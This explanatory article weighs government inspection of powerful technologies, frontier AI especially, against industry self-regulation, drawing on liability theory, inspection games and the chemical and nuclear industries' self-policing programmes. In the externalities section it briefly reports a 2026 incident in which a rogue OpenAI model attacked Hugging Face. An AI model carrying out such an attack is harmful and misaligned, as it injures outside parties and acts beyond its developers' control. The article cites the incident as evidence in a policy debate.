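# Government inspection of powerful technology products versus industry self-regulation

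## What counts as government inspection, what counts as self-regulation, and what lies between?

Government inspection and industry self-regulation are two ways to control the dangers of a product. Under *self-regulation*, an industry or firm sets its own safety rules, checks its own compliance, and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. *Inspection* means that an official, or someone acting under official authority, examines a product, its records or the place where it is made. Manufacturers and governments have argued over which to use for steamboats, medicines, chemicals, nuclear power, aircraft and cars, and in recent years for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

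Writers use "self-regulation" inconsistently. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, used it for everything from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Under this broad definition, but not the narrower one above, a company could support self-regulation and still be prosecuted for breaking its rules. Most real systems mix public and private control. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, the source of much of the current vocabulary, assumed this mixture and asked how governments could improve it.

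### Why the question has reached AI

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten of these companies in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A failure in one model could affect many people, because a developer typically offers the same model both to the public as a chatbot and to other firms, which build it into their own products.

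*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why harm from an AI model might extend beyond its customers. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly to others. One example was a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, whose victims may never have used AI. Models did not yet appear to have such abilities in 2023, and the paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which all had an interest in what any rules would require. Ball and Ramakrishnan described a less dramatic risk. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, a successful attack on it could make countless other systems malfunction, even if the model itself is not capable of causing a catastrophe.

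Two government bodies test these models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Both use *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

### From private rules to licences

At the private end of the range, a firm writes and enforces its own rules without outsiders. Such rules can be strict. Ayres and Braithwaite reported that an American drug company's headquarters sent about three inspectors to one Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

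An *industry code* is a set of rules that competing firms adopt together, usually through a trade association. The American Forest and Paper Association, for example, has required its members to follow sustainable forestry practices. A *third-party audit* is done by an organization that is neither the maker nor the government, though the maker often pays for it. Regulators can also use such audits to check compliance with public rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an experiment in which the US Environmental Protection Agency used private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check accident-prevention plans at chemical plants.

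Under *enforced self-regulation*, a firm writes its own safety rules, and the law requires it to follow them and lets an authority check that it does. Braithwaite first proposed the idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* in 1982, and the 1992 book developed it in detail. Each company drafts rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from public interest groups, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. The company's own inspectors then do most of the daily checking, and government inspectors check their work. If management overrules the compliance staff, the compliance director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is also an offence. In one of the book's examples, a coal company might write its own mine-safety rules, which the agency would reject unless it expected them to produce better results than the existing statute.

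Under *self-certification*, a maker declares that its product meets a legal standard, and the authority checks only afterwards. For American cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the safety standards but does not approve vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA then runs random compliance tests, according to its *OVSC Mission*.

With *delegation*, the authority lets the maker's own staff carry out part of the official review, as the US aviation regulator does with employees of aircraft manufacturers. A related arrangement gives the work to an industry association, which is attractive to a government short of staff. Under US securities law, for example, a dealers' association inspects its own members. According to figures cited by Ayres and Braithwaite, the association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while federal inspectors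 reached 5.5 percent of the dealers outside it in 1969. These figures don't measure how thorough the inspections were.

*Routine inspection* puts officials on the premises even when they don't suspect a violation. US law requires Department of Agriculture inspectors to be present continuously in meat plants, where they look at and smell the carcasses. *Pre-market approval* goes further, because the maker may not sell or release the product until an authority has reviewed and approved it, as with new medicines. A government can also *license* the firm itself, which may then operate only while it holds a permission that the authority can withdraw. Nuclear power is the usual example. Its operators need a licence for each site, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training among the other requirements.

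This order is rough, because an agency that approves every company's rules in advance may use more staff time than one that tests a sample of cars. Governments also combine the arrangements, for example by approving a drug and visiting the factory that makes it.

### Who writes the standard, who checks, and who can stop the product

Treating "regulation" as one task causes much confusion. Ayres and Braithwaite separated writing rules from monitoring and punishment, and pointed out that a government can hand one of these tasks to a firm and keep the others. For a product that may be dangerous, the power to stop it matters most in the end.

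A home battery that stores solar power can catch fire if it overheats. Under full self-regulation, the maker chooses the temperature limit, runs the tests and decides alone whether to recall a bad batch. Alternatively, a trade association might write the limit and a private laboratory might test against it, while shops refuse to stock any battery without the laboratory's mark. A failed test would then keep the battery off the shelves without government involvement. A government laboratory might also test the battery at the maker's invitation, against the maker's own limit. Officials would have inspected the product, but only the maker could act on a bad result. A ministry could instead write the limit into law, accept the maker's declaration that the battery complies, and order a recall after the first fires. Or it could do its own tests and forbid sales until the battery passes.

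Invited and compulsory tests can both be called "government testing", but their consequences are very different. A 2026 White House executive order set up a framework for invited tests, in which developers may voluntarily give the government limited access to certain models for a short time before release, so that it can evaluate them for national security and cybersecurity. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objected that such a review exchanges information but does not by itself supply the standards, independent evaluation and means of judging conduct that accountability needs. The organisation runs industry self-regulation programmes and was recommending the kind of work it does, but the distinction holds. The power to stop a product may also come from a different law, such as export control, under which the US government took action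 on 12 June 2026 over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

The same questions can be used to classify proposals for AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared four ways of getting developers to protect their models against theft, misuse and compromise.

| Arrangement in Mitch and colleagues | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can stop what |
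|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new federal institute | Auditors, inspectors and government testers who try to break in | The government can suspend operations |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing authorities | A third-party assessor | The government can end federal use; other sales continue |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | A third-party assessor | The consortium can withdraw its certificate |
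| Self-regulation with voluntary cooperation | Each firm | Each firm, with government help if it wants it | Each firm |

Of the four arrangements, the study rated government-enforced standards highest on both security and burden to industry, and self-regulation lowest on both. These ratings are judgements based on interviews, a literature review and case studies of seven American security regimes. Nobody has yet tried the four arrangements side by side.

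### The enforcement pyramid

An authority that can only stop a product may have little power in practice. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of a regulator that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. The penalty is so drastic that it is politically unacceptable for all but extraordinary offences, so the threat does little to deter ordinary ones.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an *enforcement pyramid*, a series of responses that grow more severe and less frequent towards the top. The agency starts with persuasion. If a firm does not comply, the agency escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, prosecution, plant closure or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation of the licence. A companion pyramid applies to whole industries. From base to top, its levels are self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, direct government rules with discretionary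 punishment, and the same rules with automatic punishment. The theory predicts that the more severe the final penalty, the less often the agency will need it, because firms that believe the threat will comply at the persuasion stage.

If that is right, self-regulation works best when firms can see that something harsher could follow, and an industry that gets every stronger power removed weakens the case for trusting it. The evidence in the book is thin, however. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found that some had enormous powers they hardly ever used, but Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their aims. An agency may leave its powers unused because firms obey, or because of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that friendly relations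 between agency and firm carry this risk, and wanted unions and citizens' groups to take part in the process to guard against it.

### Rules about equipment, results or management

The content of a standard matters, as well as who writes it. Coglianese and Lazer distinguished three kinds of regulation. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular cooling system for the imaginary battery. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum temperature, and leaves the means to the maker. *Management-based regulation* requires the firm to identify hazards, choose controls, write procedures, monitor them and correct what goes wrong.

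Meat safety shows why a government might want the last of these. Inspectors have difficulty detecting microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to analyse its production step by step, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and keep records. The plant doesn't need approval for its plan beforehand, but officials may later read the plan and the records, take samples and find a violation. A weaker law of this kind, in Massachusetts, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing that use, but not to carry them out.

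Coglianese and Lazer noted that their category, management-based regulation, resembles enforced self-regulation. They thought it strongest where officials cannot easily measure the harm a firm causes, which makes performance rules hard to apply, and where firms differ widely or their technology keeps changing, so that a rule requiring a particular technology would not suit every firm or would soon be outdated. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe fast-changing models whose dangerous properties remain hard to define or measure. That is a reason to consider management-based rules for AI, though a firm can write an excellent plan and fail to follow it.

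### Regulating the product or the company

A lawmaker must also decide what triggers regulation. Each new drug triggers its own review, while a bank's duties depend largely on features of the company, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the risks arise. A drug already on the market does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

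They argue that frontier AI is closer to banking, and that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. They mainly object to using training computation to decide which models the law covers. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later version added a minimum cost of $100 million. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They think rules based on how people use AI cover too much. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm.

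A company-based rule might instead apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, a figure given only as an example. Such a rule could let inspectors look for problems that approval of a finished model would not reveal, such as badly guarded algorithmic secrets, a saboteur on the staff or a more powerful system in internal use. It would also spare small firms. A spending threshold is easier to apply consistently, since US states may each define a "covered model" differently unless Congress uses *preemption*, a national law that cancels or blocks state laws on the same matter.

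Developers could try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. They argue that a company-based regime would still be necessary then, but perhaps not adequate, and admit they have no very good answer for the companies it would miss. They also leave room for a hybrid, in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under the rules.

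## Why might a developer's own checks, its reputation and the courts not be enough?

A frontier developer has reasons to test its models even where no law requires it to. Customers may leave after a failure, injured people may sue, and the company's own engineers may refuse to release something dangerous. Supporters of government inspection argue that these pressures weaken when the harm falls on outsiders, when only the developer can see the danger, when rivals gain time by skipping checks, and when nobody can verify the developer's promises.

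### When the harm falls on outsiders

An *externality* is a cost that a transaction imposes on people who take no part in it. A factory and its customers may both be happy with a price that leaves out the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. AI can harm outsiders too. In 2026, a rogue OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The American advocacy group Public Citizen responded with a statement, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, which concluded that voluntary industry initiatives can't replace government action. One incident is weak support for such a general conclusion, but Hugging Face was harmed as the target of an attack, not as a customer.

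The standard reply is that lawsuits can make a firm bear the losses it causes outsiders. Shavell (2008) sets out the reasoning in *Liability for Accidents*. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Suppose that $1 million of testing would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The tests would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 million, which is more than they cost, so a liable firm would buy them without an inspector requiring it.

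Courts more often apply the *negligence* rule, under which the firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This can make firms equally careful, if the court can work out how much care was enough. However, a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit the activity itself. Shavell mentioned research and development as something courts would find hard to include in a negligence standard. A developer could therefore test each model properly and still train a larger number of risky models than it would if it paid for all the harm.

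### When only the maker can see the danger

If customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and the maker would have the right incentives even without lawsuits. But a company that buys a chatbot can hardly tell whether it would help a stranger attack a power station, even if the company can judge whether its answers are useful. The company would also have little reason to pay more for a chatbot that wouldn't help the attacker.

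Officials are often no better informed than developers, and this is the developers' best argument for checking their own products. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Many researchers who stay in universities depend on companies for computing power. As a result, the people most able to find a fault usually work for a company that loses money if they find one. A developer's expertise is a good reason to let it choose the design and run most of the tests, but a much weaker reason to let only the developer see the results, because an official who couldn't build a model can still ask why the developer didn't follow up on a failed test.

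### When rivals gain time by skipping checks

Suppose two developers each plan three months of safety tests. If only one does them, the other reaches the market three months earlier. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes this kind of collective action problem as the heart of AI risk. It also notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation. They may want a rule that stops careless rivals from getting ahead, or one that smaller competitors would struggle to afford, and their public support doesn't show which.

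Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that each firm does too little safety research because the upfront costs are high and rivals benefit from the results. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in insurance as a solution, although he states that the company did not fund the article.

Supporters of self-regulation argue that safety helps developers sell their products. Business customers, for example, practically require a developer to carry general liability and cyber insurance. This argument is strong for small, frequent failures in products that people have bought, where Trout found far less evidence that markets and lawsuits go wrong. It is weaker for catastrophes, because firms share part of their reputation. After an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, the public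 might turn against every developer, including the careful ones, so the firm that caused the accident would bear only part of the industry's loss.

A rule that requires tests removes the advantage of skipping them, but only among the firms it covers. A national rule does not slow foreign developers, and American policy reflects a fear of falling behind China. Competitive pressure to skip tests also does not by itself make a government inspector necessary, because an industry code could bind all the competitors too, if they could tell who was breaking it.

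### When nobody can verify the promise

A developer that tests its product for three months and one that only claims to have done so can publish the same statement. If buyers can't tell which one did the tests, the developer that did can't charge more for them, and the other still benefits from its claim.

Reputation can distinguish safer firms from more dangerous ones when failures happen often, but it takes far too long when disasters are rare. A firm with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of ten clean years in a row, and a firm ten times safer has about a 99 percent chance. After a decade both will probably have perfect records, and the more dangerous firm may sincerely believe that its checks are good enough. An outside examiner could tell them apart much earlier, which would help the careful firm as well as the public.

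That examiner could be an insurer, which loses money when its customers have accidents. According to Trout, insurers can monitor the firm, charge more for greater risk, refuse cover to firms that don't follow safety practices, pay for safety research and even lobby for stricter laws. But insurance also creates *moral hazard*, since a firm takes less care when someone else will pay. Whether the insurer's efforts outweigh this depends largely on what it can observe. Shavell showed that if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it can set premiums that lead the firm to take the best level of care. If it can't, it will usually sell only partial cover, and the firm will tend to take too little care.

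Insurance against catastrophic AI risks mostly does not exist. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. He proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. So the most detailed proposal for using insurers as private regulators still depends on the government to create the market.

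### Lawsuits or rules: Shavell's four determinants

A government that wants to reduce accidents can make firms pay afterwards or tell them beforehand what to do. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School (1983; journal version 1984), is the standard comparison of the two approaches. It lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits are usually favoured by the firm's better knowledge of the risk and by the running costs, while rules are favoured when a firm could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

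Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the range across all firms. The regulator must set one standard to suit the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. A firm that expects to pay for its accidents, however, adjusts its care to its own risk.

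A frontier developer knows its own models and test results better than any official, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation. But there are so few of these developers that an authority could study each one instead of setting a single rule to suit the average firm. The developers may not understand the risk either. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval for frontier models, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them. Shavell extended his model to include a fact about the risk that only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the danger, a rule can correct their mistake. An intelligence agency, for instance, may know more than a developer about who is trying to misuse the developer's models.

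A court can't make a firm pay more than it owns, and a firm that couldn't pay for the harm it causes is called *judgment-proof*. If a developer with $20 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm, it won't pay for the other $80 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster of that size.

The largest companies are a partial exception. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers might not be able to, and the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets. No lawsuit could follow human extinction, which some experts consider possible.

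Governments can require developers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system modelled on the one for nuclear power, in which the developer alone is liable for certain AI catastrophes, up to a fixed limit, whether or not it was at fault. A limit might make developers less careful, though the paper argues that bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. That is a fair argument for small firms, but a low legal limit would remove a real incentive for a firm with hundreds of billions in assets to take care.

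A firm may escape liability for harm it causes. Victims may not know what harmed them, or a large loss may be spread across so many people that none of them finds it worth suing. A victim who sues must also show that the defendant caused the harm, which may be difficult if a criminal used the model along with many other tools. Courts can compensate for missed cases by raising damages. If a firm pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, Shavell's formula would multiply the damages by four. For a catastrophe, though, the higher damages would soon exceed what the firm could pay.

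A firm's limited assets and its chance of avoiding a lawsuit combine to reduce the care it takes. In Shavell's model, the firm acts as if the harm equalled the smaller of the actual harm and its assets, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. A developer with $20 billion in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued over a $100 billion disaster would therefore take only as much care as a $10 billion disaster would justify.

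Some proposals would deliberately reduce the number of lawsuits. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a system of private oversight be protected from ordinary injury suits over users' misuse of their models. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models and for breaking other laws. This exchange makes sense only if private oversight prevents more misuse than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

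Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But society pays these costs only after an accident, while a regulator must pay its staff every year. This favours lawsuits, particularly when accidents are rare. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspectors would cost little each year compared with the damage from one catastrophe.

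Whether lawsuits are enough depends on the harm. When a chatbot's bad advice costs a business some money, the victim knows what happened and the developer can pay, so lawsuits may work well enough. For a catastrophe, what matters most is that the developer may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for all the harm, and both of these favour rules. Shavell found that using both rules and lawsuits is generally best. The rules can then be less strict than they would be alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed them. One method is enough only in extreme cases. Rules are unnecessary if firms always face a lawsuit and can always pay, and lawsuits add nothing to the rules if the threat of them is weak enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI, since a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't prevent all of it. These results are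 theoretical, and they don't measure how likely a particular developer is to escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

### How often would an authority need to inspect?

A rule is of little use if firms can break it unnoticed, but an authority can't look everywhere all the time. Game theorists call this problem an *inspection game*. According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the study of these games began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to other activities where inspection is mandatory.

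Suppose a law requires a developer to run certain safety checks. Skipping them saves the developer $10 million, and the fine for getting caught is $100 million. An inspection costs the authority $1 million, and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the public. The table shows the results in millions of dollars. The public's figures count only the effects of inspecting, so they leave out any harm that an inspection couldn't prevent.

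| | Developer runs the checks | Developer skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Developer 0, public −1 | Developer −90, public +19 |
| Authority does not inspect | Developer 0, public 0 | Developer +10, public 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the authority always inspected, the developer would always run the checks, and the inspections would waste money. If the authority then stopped inspecting, the developer would start skipping the checks. In the *equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, each chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good for it.

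If the probability of an inspection is *i*, a developer that skips the checks gains 10 and expects to pay 100*i*, while one that runs them gets 0. The developer is indifferent between skipping and running them when 10 − 100*i* = 0, so *i* is 10 percent. If the probability of a violation is *v*, an inspection brings the public 20*v* on average and costs 1. The authority is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 20*v* − 1 = 0, so *v* is 5 percent.

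If the fine doubles to $200 million, the authority halves its inspection rate to 5 percent, so the violation rate stays at 5 percent. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves the violation rate to 2.5 percent.

The authority could do better if it could commit to a fixed inspection rate. If it announced a rate of 11 percent and kept to it, skipping the checks would save the developer $10 million but cost it $11 million in expected fines, so it would never skip them. But the inspectors would then find nothing year after year, and a government might be tempted to cut their budget. A legal minimum for inspections would help prevent this.

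A poor test raises both the inspection rate and the violation rate. If an inspection catches only half of the violations, the expected fine falls to 50 × *i*, so the authority must inspect twice as often, or 20 percent of the time. Each inspection is also worth half as much to the public, so violations double to 10 percent.

A fine capped at $1 million cannot deter a developer that saves $10 million by skipping its checks, however often the authority inspects. Even if the developer expected an inspection every time, it would still come out $9 million ahead, so it always skips them. Inspection could still protect the public if the authority could stop the product. If the authority could also make a developer that it catches run the missing checks, the developer would lose the saving and pay the fine, but the authority would still have to inspect about 91 percent of the time to deter violations.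 A $100 million fine could fail in the same way if an earlier release were worth $200 million to the developer.

These results assume that the two sides meet only once, that both know all the figures and care only about average gains and losses, and that every violation is deliberate. In practice, an authority deals with the same developers for years and can inspect past offenders more often. The prospect of more frequent inspections can persuade a firm to comply even when the current inspection rate is too low to do so. A $1 million fine would still be too small, because a developer inspected every year would save $9 million each time it skipped the checks. Repeated dealings can also help the developer. If it knows how many inspections the authority can carry out, it can count them and skip the checks once they have run out.

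Damage to a developer's reputation can also add to the penalty. If publicizing a violation would cost the developer $40 million in lost business, the total penalty under the $1 million cap becomes $41 million, and an inspection rate of about 24 percent would be enough to deter violations. Customers can react this way only if someone finds the violation and makes it public, so reputation and inspection can strengthen each other.

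Honest error fits the game least well. A developer may run every check and still miss a dangerous fault, and a fine can't deter a mistake that nobody chose to make. Inspection helps with such errors mainly because an inspector may notice what the developer's own engineers missed. Inspectors may also be wrong. If they wrongly fail a developer that did everything required in 5 percent of inspections, running the checks no longer fully protects it from the fine, and the authority must inspect slightly more often, about 10.5 percent of the time, to make skipping the checks unattractive.

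## What happened when earlier industries regulated themselves?

Competitors can agree on safety rules and check one another instead of waiting for a government inspector. American molecular biologists tried this in 1974, nuclear operators in 1979 and chemical makers in 1989. Each group acted because an accident, or the fear of one, threatened the whole field.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

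In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

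The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required good management but set no targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), counted over 100 management practices in its six codes. They pointed out that a company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The industry association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

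King and Lenox studied whether embarrassment, shared values and shared know-how could change companies' behaviour without penalties. They used the reports of toxic emissions that larger American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members owned about a third of the plants.

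Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the EPA's thresholds for emergency action after a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

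Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is weak evidence about the founding members. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

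The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing to it. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. The programme will look worse than it is if the companies that join are those that find pollution hardest to reduce, and better if they would have cleaned up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean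 up a plant in New Jersey, joining the voluntary programme Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. All of Dow's plants are then more likely to belong, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If pollution at the Louisiana plant changes after Dow joins, the programme is a plausible cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final estimates, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they had found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of their calculations showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither set of results shows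 the reduction the programme promised.

The method could make Responsible Care look worse than it was if, for example, a company under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical tests for faulty instruments, but such tests can't rule out every problem of this kind.

The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the benefit may be much smaller. Firms may have used the programme's advice where it also saved them money, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while neighbours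 bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

The association later tightened the programme by requiring every member, from 2005, to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The disappointing results on pollution therefore apply to the original design, in which companies assessed themselves.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

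In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979 on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

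The companies that hold the reactor licences pay for INPO. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record, and that its staff deal with workers, managers and senior executives at each plant. Inspection teams include people on loan from other operators, who know from their own work what a well-run plant looks like.

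INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps it confidential, but once a year the chief executives attend a closed session where they see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A bad grade can also cost money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates and industry pressure among the ways it holds operators to account.

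The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) owes much of its reputation to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After well over one hundred interviews, Rees described an industry whose safety practices were appalling before the Three Mile Island accident and changed dramatically afterwards, with INPO as a main cause. Rees argues that a second meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst operator, which gave good operators a strong reason to press bad ones to improve.

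Pressure from other companies had limits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and noted that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

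The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries generally. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO changed the industry's behaviour, but they can't separate its effect on safety from the regulator's.

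### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If both the lining and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

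The corrosion had developed over several years, while INPO and the NRC were both watching the plant. The plant had a programme for cleaning off boric acid and inspecting for damage, but an NRC inspection team concluded that staff had not carried it out effectively. Nuclear Engineering International reported the team's finding that signs of corrosion had existed since at least 1998.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined why the NRC missed the problem. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but didn't recognise what these signs meant. The agency also considered the owner a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. When the NRC asked operators to check for cracked tubes by the end of 2001, the owner asked to wait until the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut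 the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The risk estimate it relied on was flawed and too low, but even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted.

According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a lessons-learned task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience. INPO existed largely to spread such experience between plants, so it failed at one of its main jobs. INPO's assessments are confidential, which may make managers more candid with its inspectors but also prevents outsiders from judging the inspectors' work. For example, the public can't easily find out whether INPO's teams had warned the owner.

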